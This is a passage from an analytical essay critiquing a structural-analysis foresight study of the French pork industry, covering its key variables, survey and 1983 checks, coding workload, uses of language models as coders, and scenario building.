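A zero in Godet's matrix means that a group considered a pair of variables and decided the first does not directly influence the second. With 12 variables, the group has to consider 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs. In the adapted method, a zero means only that the researchers found no such influence in the source. The interviewee may have rejected the link, forgotten it, or thought it too obvious to mention.

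The team recognises this ambiguity in slides on the site of the research network IN-OVIVE, which describe a different way of analysing the same kind of data. The slides suggest that people may have forgotten a rarely mentioned variable or may consider it unimportant. The ranking gives the variable a low score in either case.

Energy is probably the variable that the method most clearly underrates. The researchers note that the interviews took place before the war in Ukraine, and that energy is an underlying cause that does not come to mind first when people discuss French pork. Chaib and colleagues add that stakeholders may find it hard to imagine how a gas crisis would affect the industry. These explanations are plausible, but they also raise a serious objection to the method, because structural analysis should reveal underlying causes that people overlook. Godet's group would at least have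 had to ask whether energy acts on each of the other eleven variables. The adapted method counts energy's effects only if someone mentions them. It also calculates indirect links separately for each source, so it cannot combine one person's remark about energy and costs with another's about costs and farm closures.

Some work on cognitive maps treats omissions as missing information. Panda and Kosko start from experts whose maps each lack at least one variable, and use a mixture of the maps to approximate the missing parts. That method would be needlessly complicated for 12 variables, when the researchers can ask the interviewees directly. Their later questionnaire asked how important each variable was, but not how the variables were linked. Asking one person about all 132 pairs would try their patience. If each of the 12 interviewees answered 33 of them, however, every pair would get three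 answers, and the researchers would know which zeros meant there was no link and which meant nobody had mentioned one.

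## Two checks on the key variables

Chaib, Macombe and Thomopoulos checked their four key variables in two ways. They asked the interviewees which of the 12 variables mattered most, and they applied the adapted method to the matrix of a foresight study from 1983. Each check supports two of the four key variables, and job attractiveness is the only one that both support.

### The questionnaire

The team worried that a group discussion might have brought out key variables that separate interviews missed. In place of a discussion, it sent the interviewees a questionnaire to "confirm, complete or change" its list. Chaib explains that the questionnaire mixed the key variables with the other eight, in French alphabetical order, and gave two or three modalities for each. The team expected people who saw an unfamiliar variable to realise that somebody else thought it was key, and to ask themselves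 whether it was.

Respondents rated each variable's importance for the next three to five years on a five-point scale from very low to very high. They were told to rate no more than five variables "high" or "very high", and the team hoped these would be the four key variables and production costs. Ten of the 12 interviewees replied, some by phone with a researcher. The table counts each "high" or "very high" rating as a vote.

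| Variable | Place in the team's ranking | Very high | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | Key | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Job attractiveness | Key | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Product prices | Excluded | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Production costs | Output | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Communication | Excluded | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Consumption modes | Excluded | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Market access | Probable output | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Institutional context | Probable output | 0 | 3 | 3 |
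| Production and processing | Excluded | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Energy | Excluded | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Value-chain structure | Key | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Technical progress | Key | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The survey confirmed only half of the list. Social acceptability and job attractiveness did well, but value-chain structure got only two votes and technical progress got none.

The votes add up to 52, but ten people with five votes each could cast only 50. At least one respondent must have exceeded the limit, which Chaib does not mention. The error hardly matters, because removing two votes from other variables would not improve the result for technical progress.

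The four key variables received 4.5 votes each on average, the five excluded ones 4.4, and the three outputs and probable outputs 4.0. A variable's rank therefore barely predicted how many votes it got.

With ten respondents, some of these results could easily be due to chance. If everyone had ticked five of the 12 variables at random, each variable would have received just over four votes on average. A given variable would get nine or more votes about once in 400 surveys, and none about once in 220. The support for social acceptability and the lack of it for technical progress are therefore probably real. The other two results are much less certain, because a given variable would get seven or more votes about 7% of the time and two or fewer about 14%. Job attractiveness also got most of its votes from ratings of "high". If only "very high" counts, it has two votes, the same as energy, and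 consumption modes come second with four.

Even a perfect match would have shown only that the ranking reflects what the interviewees think, and they could all be wrong about the future of French pork. They also supplied much of the material for the ranking, so they are not independent judges of it.

### The team's explanations

Chaib accepts that the survey gave different results from the interviews but writes that this "does not discredit our work". The team sent the questionnaires almost a year after the interviews. By then, France had gone through several more waves of Covid, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and feed prices had risen. The team concludes that current events strongly influence people's opinions.

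Some of the votes fit this explanation. More expensive feed would make people think about production costs, which got six votes, and about what shoppers would pay, which got seven. But the war also pushed up energy prices and disrupted trade, yet energy got only two votes and market access three. It is also hard to see why these events would make people lose interest in technology. High costs might have discouraged farmers from buying robots, but they might equally have made labour-saving machines more attractive. Chaib does not separately explain why technology got no votes.

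If a year of news can change people's priorities this much, a ranking from 2021 interviews is a poor basis for scenarios that run to 2024 or 2026.

The team has no questionnaire from 2021 to compare with the later one, so it cannot tell whether the interviewees changed their minds or gave different answers because the question was different. It does have a matrix for each interviewee, so it could compare each person's votes with the variables that were prominent in their interview. If people who had linked technology to everything else now rated it as unimportant, the team could call them and ask why. Technical progress may also rank high because of the nine documents, which were part of the ranking but not the vote. Ranking the variables from the 12 interviews alone would show whether they are the reason.

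The team has a more specific explanation for value-chain structure. It considers this variable "undoubtedly key" but says the respondents do not believe the industry's structure can change within three to five years. This is plausible over such a short period, but if the respondents are right, the structure is effectively constant and the study has little reason to build scenarios around it.

Broussolle (1980) gives a rule for this situation in *Prévision et prospective*, a set of notes on the scenario method. He says that a team may have to drop a very high-ranking variable if it thinks the variable is unlikely to change before the study's horizon. His example is climate change, which suggests using the rule with care. The pork team could have asked respondents how likely each variable was to change by 2026. It would then have known whether they thought structure was unimportant or just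 unlikely to change.

### Importance is not influence

The questionnaire and the ranking also measure different things. The ranking is based on how many links leave and reach each variable. Respondents could take "importance" to mean that, but they could also take it to mean how much a variable matters to their own business, or how worried they are about it. A pig farmer might rate the price of pork as very important because his income depends on it, even if he doesn't believe that it drives the rest of the industry.

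Product prices and production costs both did well in the vote, although neither is a key variable. Both are largely results of other things, and people often care more about results than about causes. This probably explains part of the mismatch between the vote and the key variables.

It also means that the votes are weak evidence for or against a variable. If structural analysis is supposed to find hidden variables that people underestimate, a low vote for one of them does not count against it. But then the team cannot reasonably count the nine votes for social acceptability as support while discounting the zero for technical progress.

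The team decided against asking people to sort the variables into key, entry, output and excluded ones, because most of them did not know the terms. That was sensible, but the team could have asked about the same ideas in ordinary language, with questions such as "If this changed, how many of the other things on the list would change as a result?" and "How many of the other things on the list could change this one?" The answers would have given a rough measure of each variable's influence and dependence.

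### Is it a Delphi survey?

Chaib presents the questionnaire as the "second step of a Delphi consultation". Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s as a way to collect expert opinion. Experts answer separately and anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts can then revise their own answers.

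The comparison with Delphi is partly fair. Many Delphi studies begin with open questions and turn the replies into a list for the experts to rate, which is roughly what the interviews and questionnaire did. But without a further round, the exercise was an ordinary survey of ten people. The questionnaire showed them which variables were on the list but gave no arguments, and they never got to see each other's ratings and reconsider. In another round, they could have learned that nobody had rated technical progress highly and said whether they agreed.

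A full Delphi would have had limits too. Broussolle notes that the technique is fairly good at collecting opinions and bringing them together but ignores the interactions between events, which are the subject of the ranking. Chaib concedes that a Delphi consultation raises awareness less effectively than discussion between peers.

In the classic method, a team can use Delphi or a similar survey to shorten a long list of key variables. The pork team also describes the questionnaire as one of two ways of identifying them. However, the votes did not change its list of four key variables. The team said it would pay particular attention to product prices, communication and consumption when it described the chosen scenarios in detail.

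### The 1983 study of Brittany

The second check uses *Scénarios pour l'agriculture bretonne (1980-2000)*, a 1983 book by Broussolle, Daucé and colleagues at INRA, the French national institute for agricultural research. Chaib and colleagues describe it as an earlier application of Godet's method to pork in Brittany, but it covers the future of Breton agriculture as a whole.

The working group's slides, *Groupe de travail INRA Scénarios agriculture bretonne* (Broussolle, Audroing and colleagues, 1982), cover milk, poultry, cereals, beef, vegetables and potatoes as well as pork. One of their four preset scenarios has family farms that raise pigs and dairy cows together. Unless the book contains a separate matrix for pork, which Chaib and colleagues do not mention, its participants were judging links for all of Breton farming. The modern study covers a single product, but across France and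 from the farm to the shop.

The procedure also differed. The INRA researchers chose the variables before the workshops began, and the participants only judged, pair by pair, which ones acted on which. The researchers treated all the variables as important to some degree and sorted them into three categories: agriculture, the agri-food industry, and the economic and social environment of agriculture. In a later account of the work, *Tentative regional projections building up scenarios for agriculture in Brittany*, Broussolle, Daucé and Poupa (1988) write that they did not rely exclusively on a pre-established, formal method.

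### Fitting old variables under new headings

The 1983 variables were much more detailed than the 12 modern ones. To compare the two studies, Chaib and colleagues grouped several of the old variables under each modern one, as the adapted method does with concepts. They then calculated influence and dependence from the regrouped matrix.

Three variables came out as key for 1983: job attractiveness, value-chain structure and production costs. The first two are still key, while production costs have become an output. Technical progress and social acceptability are key now but were not in 1983. Chaib and colleagues read the addition of social acceptability as a sign of greater concern about animal welfare, health and pollution. The old list also contained economic growth, which has no modern equivalent.

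Chaib and colleagues acknowledge a "possible bias" from remodelling the old data. The bias could be large, because a heading that takes in many of the old variables collects more links and can become key even if none of those variables stood out in the original matrix.

The paper does not list the old variables placed under each modern heading, so readers cannot check for this. The comparison labels the jobs variable "Evolution of the jobs of the pork value chain", which is broader than job attractiveness. It could cover a fall in the number of farmers, whatever people thought of the work. The researchers also sorted the old variables themselves, already knowing the modern headings. It would be safer to have someone who had not seen the modern ranking sort them, and to publish the resulting table.

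The adapted method's stability test does not work on the 1983 data either. The test requires a margin based on the highest scores in any one source. The 1983 data have only one matrix, so that margin is at least as large as any variable's total score, and no variable can pass. The three old key variables presumably qualified by scoring above the two averages, which is an easier test than the four modern ones had to pass.

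### Reliability over forty years

Chaib and colleagues find it "reassuring" that some of the key variables are the same and conclude that the method is reliable. Researchers normally call a method reliable if it gives the same result when repeated on the same subject. These two studies had different subjects, participants and ways of collecting links, and were forty years apart. A large overlap under such different conditions could be impressive, but this one is small. Chaib and colleagues mention processing, consumption, communication and product prices only in connection with the present industry, which suggests that the two studies share eight headings at most. Three of those eight drawn at random would include at least two of today's four key variables half the time.

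The differences are just as hard to interpret. Technical progress has become a key variable, but the 1982 slides discuss it in every scenario, so the earlier group had not overlooked it. Production costs may have changed category because the industry changed, or because the 1983 participants had to consider every pair of variables and the modern interviewees did not.

Chaib and colleagues attribute some of the changes to respondents' "illusions" and their sensitivity to the issues of their own time. If agreement with 1983 shows that the method is reliable and disagreement shows that the respondents were under an illusion, no result could count against the method.

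Chaib and colleagues cite an example of a stricter test. In 2014 Graham Turner compared the results of the world model behind *The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972, with what had happened since. The Breton study looked ahead to 2000, so an economic historian could test it in a similar way, by working out which changes in Breton farming between 1980 and 2000 set off the others and checking whether jobs, farm structure and costs were among them. The re-analysis instead compares two rankings that the same three researchers calculated from people's opinions about influence, so it does not show whether the key variables of 1983 turned out to matter.

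### Comparing the two checks

| Variable | Ranking today | Survey votes (of 10) | Ranking from the 1983 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job attractiveness | Key | 7 | Key |
| Social acceptability | Key | 9 | Not key |
| Value-chain structure | Key | 2 | Key |
| Technical progress | Key | 0 | Not key |
| Production costs | Output | 6 | Key |
| Energy | Excluded | 2 | Excluded |

Job attractiveness is the best supported of the four, though its seven votes could be due to chance and the 1983 result comes from a study of farming as a whole. Chaib writes that recruitment was already the pork industry's main concern 40 years ago, but the comparison cited is too indirect to establish this.

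Neither check supports including technical progress among the key variables. It is there only because of the count of links in the 21 sources. The team should have taken the survey seriously enough to at least test what happens without this variable.

The results of the checks differ most clearly on value-chain structure, perhaps because of the difference in time horizon. The Breton study covered the next 20 years, long enough for farms to merge, close or move, while the questionnaire covered three to five years. Structure could be decisive over the longer period but nearly irrelevant over the shorter one. If so, both results are right, and it was a mistake to expect one list of key variables to suit both horizons.

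Both checks indicate that production costs are a key variable, but the modern ranking does not. Six of the ten respondents rated costs highly, and costs were key when a group had to consider every pair of variables. Neither result is strong evidence alone, but together they suggest that the interviews underrated how much costs influence the rest of the industry.

The team's conclusions from the two checks are also hard to reconcile. It attributes the survey result to opinions that shifted within a year, but takes the partial match with 1983 as evidence that the method gives reliable results across four decades. Both could be true if some concerns are permanent and others change with the news. The team would then need to tell the two kinds apart before choosing variables for its scenarios, and it can't do that from a single round of interviews.

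Energy scores low in every column, so the two checks and the modern ranking agree on this variable. They may all be wrong, and the researchers had expected energy to be key. Both checks rely on the judgement of people who know the industry, so neither can correct an oversight that those people share.

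## The workload and attempts to reduce it

A second coder, another round of questions or a group meeting would have made the pork study's key variables easier to trust, but the study was already slow. Chaib and colleagues spent 12 months on its first stage, from choosing the interviewees to producing the first set of scenarios.

### Where the time goes

In the classic method, the group spends most of its meeting time filling in the matrix. A list of *n* variables produces *n*(*n* − 1) questions, so 70 variables produce 70 × 69 = 4,830. Arcade and colleagues allow a seminar of two to three days for a list of that length. With seven working hours a day, the group has 10 to 16 seconds per question.

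A group can only keep up that pace if most answers are a quick "no", as they should be if about 20% of the cells end up filled. If a three-day group spends five seconds on each of the 3,864 pairs it rejects, it has just under a minute for each of the 966 links it accepts. In that time it has to ask Godet's three questions, argue, and agree on a grade. The idea that a group carefully debates every pair is therefore somewhat idealised.

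Splitting a large group in two shortens the meeting for a list of 70 variables by only about a quarter. The two halves can work at the same time, each on the 1,190 pairs within its own block of 35 variables, but the full group still has to consider the 2,450 pairs that cross between the blocks. Halving the list to 35 variables would remove three quarters of the questions, but it would also remove detail that might have changed the ranking.

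Arcade and colleagues estimate that a complete structural analysis takes three to six months if meetings are held at a pace senior managers can accept. For teams with less than three months, they mention simpler workshops run by the French foresight group GERPA, in which participants brainstorm about factors of change and try to discard received ideas. They treat these workshops as a starting point, not a substitute for the full analysis.

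The pork study's 12 months are not directly comparable with these figures, because they cover more steps and fell during a pandemic, and because the team does not give its working hours. But the 12 interviews, at an hour to an hour and a half each, took 12 to 18 hours of stakeholders' time, whereas a seminar of 12 people would have taken 168 to 252 hours. The adapted method therefore saved the stakeholders roughly nine tenths of their time, but it added work for the researchers, who had to transcribe the interviews, extract and group more than 600 phrases, and draw 21 maps.

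### Why a group needs no coder

The researchers had to merge phrases by hand only because the stakeholders never met. In a group, if a farmer talks about "weekend wages" and a slaughterhouse manager about "labour cost", someone can ask them whether they mean the same thing. If they do, the group can use one term from then on. A coder with two transcripts has to infer the answer from context.

Documents make this harder because the same idea may appear under one technical term in a report and several improvised ones in an interview. Chaib and colleagues point out that an author has time to proofread and to use one term throughout, whereas an interviewee has a few seconds to find the words.

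Settling the wording is a separate task for the coder. A group also spends time on it when writing its glossary, but as part of a discussion it needs to have anyway.

### The MyChoice comparison

To see whether software could speed up this task, the team also coded its 21 texts with MyChoice, a web application from INRAE, the successor to INRA. Thomopoulos, Cufi and Le Breton designed it to compare alternatives, such as white and wholegrain bread, by collecting the arguments for and against each (*A Generic Software to Support Collective Decision in Food Chains*, 2020).

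MyChoice stores each argument in separate fields, including the type of stakeholder who made it, the alternative, whether the argument is for or against, a property of the alternative, the value of that property, and the aim it serves or harms. In a debate about diets, for example, the property might be "vitamin B12" and the value "deficient". Properties correspond to criteria in the adapted method, aims correspond to concepts, and the broader headings above the aims correspond to variables.

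| | Adapted method | MyChoice |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 626 | 313 |
| Concepts | 169 | 237 |
| Variables | 12 | 16 |
| Criteria per concept, as reported | 4 | 2 |
| Criteria per concept, calculated from the totals | 3.7 | 1.3 |

MyChoice has half as many criteria because it records values and evaluations separately from the phrase itself. If one source complains that feed prices are high and another that they are unstable, the adapted method records two criteria, while MyChoice records one property, the price of feed, with two values.

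MyChoice has more concepts because each one can belong to only one variable. In the adapted method, "negative media gaze" could belong to three variables at once. In MyChoice, the coder has to choose one of them or create more specific concepts, such as media criticism of farms and media criticism of processed meat. This rule has the advantage of preventing links from being counted twice, which can happen when variables share concepts.

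Four of the 16 variables (societal, ethical, environmental and psychological) make up social acceptability. Eleven others match variables in the adapted method, and the last, a "sanitary" heading for health matters, has no counterpart. Chaib and colleagues write that they could combine some of the variables to get back to the original 12. Their totals imply that they split the health heading's 26 arguments among four variables rather than merging it into one, with about ten each going to technical progress and institutional context.

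The reported average of two criteria per concept does not fit the other figures, since 313 properties for 237 concepts is an average of 1.3. The team may have counted arguments instead of properties. Its breakdown by variable adds up to roughly 440 arguments, or about 1.9 per concept.

MyChoice also calculates an "attitude", a score between 0 and 1 for how well an alternative meets the aims that people have expressed. Thomopoulos and colleagues define it as

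attitude = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *b*<sub>*i*</sub> *e*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the arguments about aim *i* that favour the alternative, and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is that aim's share of all the arguments in the debate. If nobody has made an argument about the alternative for some aim, the tool sets *e*<sub>*i*</sub> to a neutral 0.5.

In the pork study the alternative was "pursuing business as usual". Suppose the sources offer 12 arguments about it. Six concern keeping costs down, and two of those are favourable. Three concern attracting young workers, none favourable, and three concern affordable pork, all favourable. The attitude is

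6/12 × 2/6 + 3/12 × 0 + 3/12 × 1 = 0.42,

which is simply the five favourable arguments divided by 12. The formula always reduces to this share when there is only one alternative.

The published scores run from 0.37 for social acceptability to 0.6 for production and processing, but they don't all follow from the formula. The psychological part of social acceptability has five arguments, all unfavourable, so the formula gives 0, but the published score is 0.2. Perhaps the database also held arguments about other alternatives, which would have added aims with the neutral value.

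A low attitude means that the sources think the industry's present course serves an aim badly. It does not measure how much one variable influences another, so MyChoice cannot identify key variables, as Chaib and colleagues acknowledge. Their slides propose a "weighted variance" as a first step:

variance between stakeholders × (number of stakeholders who mention the variable / number of arguments about it).

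This would find the variables on which people disagree about the industry's prospects. That disagreement is useful to know about, and the adapted method's totals hide it, but it is not influence either. The weighting is also odd. If ten people mention each of two variables and the variances are equal, the variable with 60 arguments scores a third as high as the one with 20.

The comparison also does not show that MyChoice saves time. Chaib and colleagues call the tool easier to use, and it does keep a list of aims that the coder can choose from later, but they did not record the hours spent on either method. The coder still has to assign every property to an aim and every aim to a variable. The same team also coded the texts both ways, so its experience with one method probably helped with the other, and the close match between the two lists is unsurprising. A fair trial would give the texts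 to two new coders, one for each method, and time them.

### Language models as coders

Chaib and colleagues conclude that MyChoice would be more useful if it could combine criteria and concepts fully automatically. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now attempt this. Their performance depends on which part of the coding they do.

Large language models do best when people have already defined the headings. For *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), two experts in humanitarian needs assessment coded transcripts with a well-specified codebook and plenty of time. The top models agreed with their coding 87% to 93% of the time, and several models matched the average human coder. Many aid organisations probably fall short of the experts' standard in routine work, where coders have less time and guidance.

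The tool described in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) lets researchers trace how a model reached each judgement. In a test on 23 interviews about research data, the model counted mentions of three topics. Its counts matched the human counts exactly in 83% to 87% of the transcripts and were never off by more than one. This is a good result, although equal counts don't prove that the model and the humans picked the same passages.

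A model could sort the pork study's concepts under the 12 variables in minutes, providing the independent second coding that the study lacked.

Coding without a codebook is harder to judge because there is no agreed answer. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), people and models labelled sentences in their own words, and agreement among the people was low. The human coders were very good at difficult, abstract sentences but tended to overcomplicate simple ones, and on those the models stayed closer to the reference labels.

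*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used 21 interviews with survivors of firearm violence, which makes it close in size to the pork study. The human coders produced 41 initial codes, grouped them into 11, and spent an average of 12 hours each. The researchers then ran 118 experiments with small versions of Llama, Meta's open model. These produced an average of 3,072 different codes before grouping, and as many as 16,000 when the researchers fed the interviews in as pairs of short chunks. The best runs captured all 11 human codes, but a list of thousands would capture almost anything. A pork team with 3,000 criteria would have a worse vocabulary problem than before, unless a program also merged them. Automatic grouping took less than five minutes in this study.

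Coding for the pork study probably took longer than these 12 hours, because it was finer and one of the documents ran to 222 pages. But even if it took ten times as long, that would be three working weeks per coder. Most of the study's 12 months must have gone on other things, such as finding interviewees, waiting for replies and drawing the maps. Automatic coding would therefore shorten the study by weeks at most.

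Models can also miss material. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without extra material, it found 56% of the excerpts that human coders had selected. A version with its own knowledge base found 29%, and the counts imply that the plain version had found all of these too. Both versions chose short passages, averaging 22 and 18 words, and most of the plain version's passages lay inside longer human ones. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so these percentages are out of date. The type of error still matters, because a phrase that the model misses is left out of the ranking.

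*LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes a design in which researchers read and organise the excerpts before they involve a model. The model then proposes codes and justifies them, people check the codes, the model proposes themes, and people check those too. These checks should catch most wrong codes but are less likely to catch missing ones, because reviewers mostly react to the codes they are shown. A team could look for missing codes by coding two or three transcripts entirely by hand and comparing the results with the model's.

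### Extracting links and filling the matrix

Drawing a cognitive map is harder than sorting phrases because the coder has to decide which factors each source believes influence which others. *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early attempt to extract causal structure from text, partly with foresight in mind. The main difficulty it reports is that causal statements in text are rare, vague and ambiguous. A farmer who says that "since the robots came, nobody wants to take over the farm" may mean that the robots caused the change, or only that it happened after they arrived. A better model cannot always resolve this ambiguity, but it could flag the sentence so that someone can ask the farmer.

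Other researchers skip the interviews and have a language model supply the variables and links. Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, automated part of the Sensitivity Model, a method by the German systems thinker Frederic Vester that resembles structural analysis. Their program, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, works in four steps.

1. It names at least five stakeholders and plays each in turn to propose three to five variables.
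2. It merges near-duplicates and records which variables went into each merger.
3. It scores every ordered pair from 0 to 3 and adds a plus or minus sign for the direction of the effect.
4. It adds up the rows and columns and classifies the variables by whether they are above or below the averages.

Vester's "critical" variables are above average on both sums, so they meet the same rule as the adapted method's key variables.

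Pehlke and Jansen ran the program 100 times on a case that a Swedish institute had studied with human participants, the transport of clothing from Shanghai to the Nordic countries. On average, the program found 55.5% of the 26 variables in the human study, with individual runs ranging from 23% to 81%. It gave the variables it found the same role as the human study 57% of the time. Multiplying the two averages suggests that it found and gave the same role to only about three in ten of the human study's variables. The matching was also fairly lenient, because one broad variable from the program could match several from the human study.

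These figures are hard to interpret without a second human group because, as Pehlke and Jansen note, two workshops on the same subject might not agree any better. They do not report separately how often the program chose the same critical variables, which a team looking for key variables would most want to know. GPT-5 Thinking graded the runs at an average of 93 out of 100, the same as the human study, but this result is less convincing because GPT-5 Thinking is closely related to the model it was grading.

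Fuel prices, an obvious factor in transport, appeared in 99% of the runs. Energy is also an obvious factor in pig farming, yet the first seven sources in the pork study did not mention its price. A model's list of variables could be an easy way to check for such omissions.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, go further and replace the whole panel with one Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They had it play five experts on Germany's energy transition, with instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each and judged how every state of one factor affects every state of the others. This required 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 judgements, each with a score and a level of confidence, which few human panels would have the patience to make.

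Ross and Ross argue that human panels are small, that dominant members sway them, and that records of dissent are rare. Their simulated panel leaves a full transcript, so a reader can look up the reasoning behind any score. But the workshop transcripts total more than 250,000 words, about 17 hours of reading at an ordinary pace. The five simulated experts are also all the same model and probably share its blind spots. The German case is a proof of concept and does not show whether real experts would have given similar scores.

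*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared models with people on a related task. It had panels of five simulated experts estimate cybersecurity risks over two rounds, then compared their estimates with those of human panels. The widest gap was on a task called "Unbreakable", where the models estimated a 51–61% chance of success and the humans 30–39%. The humans had noted that the available data made this task look harder than it was, so the models may have been closer to the truth.

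None of these studies tested the adapted method or Godet's own. The simulated panels would not replace the adapted method anyway, because its ranking is supposed to reflect what people in the industry think. A direct test would be easy to set up. A team could give a current model the pork transcripts, have it extract the criteria, concepts and links, and see whether the same four key variables come out.

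### Whether the labour is worth saving

Personal computers had made the calculations and charts quick, but Arcade, Godet and their co-authors saw no effect on the main phase of the work, which is bringing a varied group of experts together to discuss a problem. They also doubted that groupware, software for working together over a network, could replace unstructured discussion. They thought any improvement in the technique should be judged by its effect on participation.

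By that standard, a model that fills in 4,830 cells overnight removes most of the reason for the exercise, because the participants would not have considered the pairs, learned what their colleagues meant by a word, or come to regard the result as their own.

The argument is much weaker for the adapted method. No stakeholders are present when the researchers group phrases, so automating that step takes nothing away from them. The researchers would lose some of the familiarity with the interviews that they need later to describe the scenarios. Reading the transcripts would restore most of it and take far less time than coding them.

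The benefit of doing the work together is an assumption based on practitioners' experience, even for the classic method. Participants spend under a minute on each accepted link and a few seconds on each rejected one, so many of the 4,830 questions cannot involve much learning. Researchers could test the assumption by having one group fill in a matrix and giving a similar group a finished one to criticise. Six months later, they could ask both groups which variables matter, why, and whether anyone has acted on them.

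Until someone runs such a trial, it seems sensible to automate the sorting and keep the discussion. At a minute each, the 132 pairs in the pork study would take a group a little over two hours. The pork team had good reasons to avoid a long series of video meetings, but those reasons apply much less to a single session of that length. If a model had done the first round of coding, the team could have used the time saved to check the result and hold the meeting.

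## Building scenarios from the key variables

The pork team had four key variables with two modalities each. Choosing one modality for each variable gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, each the outline of a possible future. A third modality for every key variable would have raised the total to 81. Combining all 12 variables, with two modalities each, would have produced 4,096.

### From 16 combinations to six scenarios

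Chaib and colleagues removed the combinations whose modalities they thought incompatible, which left eight. They then merged two that went well together. This should have left seven, but they ended up with six and do not explain the difference.

In their French account, Chaib and colleagues give one example of an incompatible combination, in which the public rejects pig farming as it is today and the industry does not modernise, yet its jobs become attractive. Excluding this case removes only two of the 16 combinations, because it fixes three of the four variables. The team does not explain why it removed the other six.

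The table lists the scenarios in the team's order, from the smallest departure from current trends to the largest. "Location" is the French account's version of value-chain structure.

| Scenario | Jobs | Technology | Location | Public attitude | French output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Unattractive | No real change | West | Poor image | Falls gradually |
| Technologies to the rescue | Unattractive | Widespread automation | West | Mediocre image | Stable or slightly up |
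| A more attractive value-chain | Attractive | Much better working conditions | West | More accepting | Stable |
| Regional magnet/Compromise | Attractive | No notable progress | West | New compromise | Stable |
| A two-faced value-chain | Attractive on small farms | Modernisation in the West | Small farms spread, large ones stay | Strong demands | Stable |
| Stop in the West | Unattractive | No notable progress | Spread across France | Total rejection | Falls very sharply |

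The first four scenarios cover every combination of jobs and technology for an industry that stays in the West. In the last two, farms spread across the country. No two scenarios differ only in social acceptability, so the team could have left out that variable, which received the most votes in its survey, and still had six distinct combinations. Acceptability does, however, help explain why farms leave the West.

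### Two scenarios and their modalities

Business as usual and Stop in the West have two modalities in common: unattractive jobs and little new technology.

In the business-as-usual scenario, farms keep growing until they are too expensive for a successor to buy. Import competition holds down the price of pork, and the industry's image remains poor despite some efforts on animal welfare, health and the environment. Production costs are volatile and tend to rise, while pork stays affordable in the shops.

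In the "Stop in the West" scenario, the owners of large farms can't find buyers, and nobody can build new pig housing in the region. The public demands pigs kept on straw and an end to "green algae", the seaweed that feeds on nitrates from farmland and rots on Breton beaches, and strict regulations follow. Small and medium farms spread across the country and sell through short supply chains. Pork becomes scarce and expensive, and only a few specialities, such as Bayonne ham, find growing markets abroad.

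Much of the second story follows from its modalities. Public rejection stops new buildings, unattractive jobs leave farms without successors, and the change in structure moves production elsewhere. But the scarcity doesn't follow from them, because business as usual already includes competition from imports, and supermarkets could buy more pork from Spain or Denmark if French output collapsed. Pork would be scarce only if something also limited imports. Market access is not a key variable, so the researchers had to decide for themselves whether imports would be limited.

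The speed is doubtful too. The team says its scenarios describe a trend that could emerge in five years, not a settled situation. A nationwide network of small farms and local workshops would take much longer to build.

A set of modalities should include the present situation, because otherwise it can't be used to build a business-as-usual scenario. The main paper gives social acceptability two modalities, outright rejection and consensus. Neither describes 2021, when people complained about pig farms but the farms kept growing. The French account solves this by redefining the first modality as the persistence of today's rejection.

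The excluded variables also appear in the scenario descriptions. Better communication makes jobs attractive in both "A more attractive value-chain" and "Regional magnet/Compromise", although the ranking had put communication among the variables with little influence. This change in jobs sets the two scenarios apart from business as usual.

### Changing one key variable

Technical progress received no votes in the survey, so it is the obvious variable to try leaving out. Without it, business as usual merges with "Technologies to the rescue", and "A more attractive value-chain" merges with "Regional magnet/Compromise". This reduces the six scenarios to four, which differ in whether the jobs are attractive and whether the farms stay in the West or spread.

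The team could have replaced it with production costs, for which it had already found two modalities, under control and fluctuating. This would have given 16 different combinations. In one of them, young people want to raise pigs but banks refuse to lend to them, because nobody can predict next year's feed prices. None of the six published scenarios resembles this. Costs appear in most of them, but as a result of other changes. No scenario starts from a jump in feed or energy prices, the kind of shock that hit the industry in 2022.

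A drawback of the replacement is that automation would become a detail within the scenarios, although it could affect how slaughterhouses use the project's new screening tests. A scenario about technology may be worth having to explore that effect, even if technology does not drive the industry.

This suggests that whether the four variables were truly the most influential matters less than whether they produce useful scenarios. The project needed futures in which its tests would perform differently, and the contrast between large plants in the West and small ones across France provides them.

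### The four scenarios of 1983

The researchers who studied Breton agriculture in 1983 chose their scenarios before they had any ranking. Chaib and colleagues list them as slow growth, strong growth, a disrupted economy with protectionism, and "other development", in which a political will to change the system leads to different values and a different distribution of power. The slow-growth scenario corresponds to business as usual today.

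The four scenarios came from a 1979 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and a 1980 study for the French planning commission. The economist Jacques Lesourne wrote the 1980 study and, as Godet recalls, had headed the OECD's Interfutures project for three years. The scenarios may therefore owe a lot to his outlook. The Breton team worked out what each scenario would mean for every variable on its list, and used its key variables only to enrich the descriptions.

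Chaib and colleagues call this an inconsistency. They point out that the four scenarios look like combinations of state intervention, economic growth and social acceptability, but when they reworked the 1983 matrix, they singled out jobs, production costs and the structure of the industry. If the matrix shows which variables matter most, it seems odd to build the scenarios on other variables.

A region cannot control economic growth or world trade, but both can transform its farming. The adapted method's definition of a key variable tends to exclude such outside forces. The Breton team started from national and international scenarios, which ensured that its participants considered protectionism. The modern set has no equivalent. A team could account for outside forces and still build scenarios from the key variables by first choosing two or three outside conditions, then combining the variables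 within each.

### What Godet adds between the variables and the scenarios

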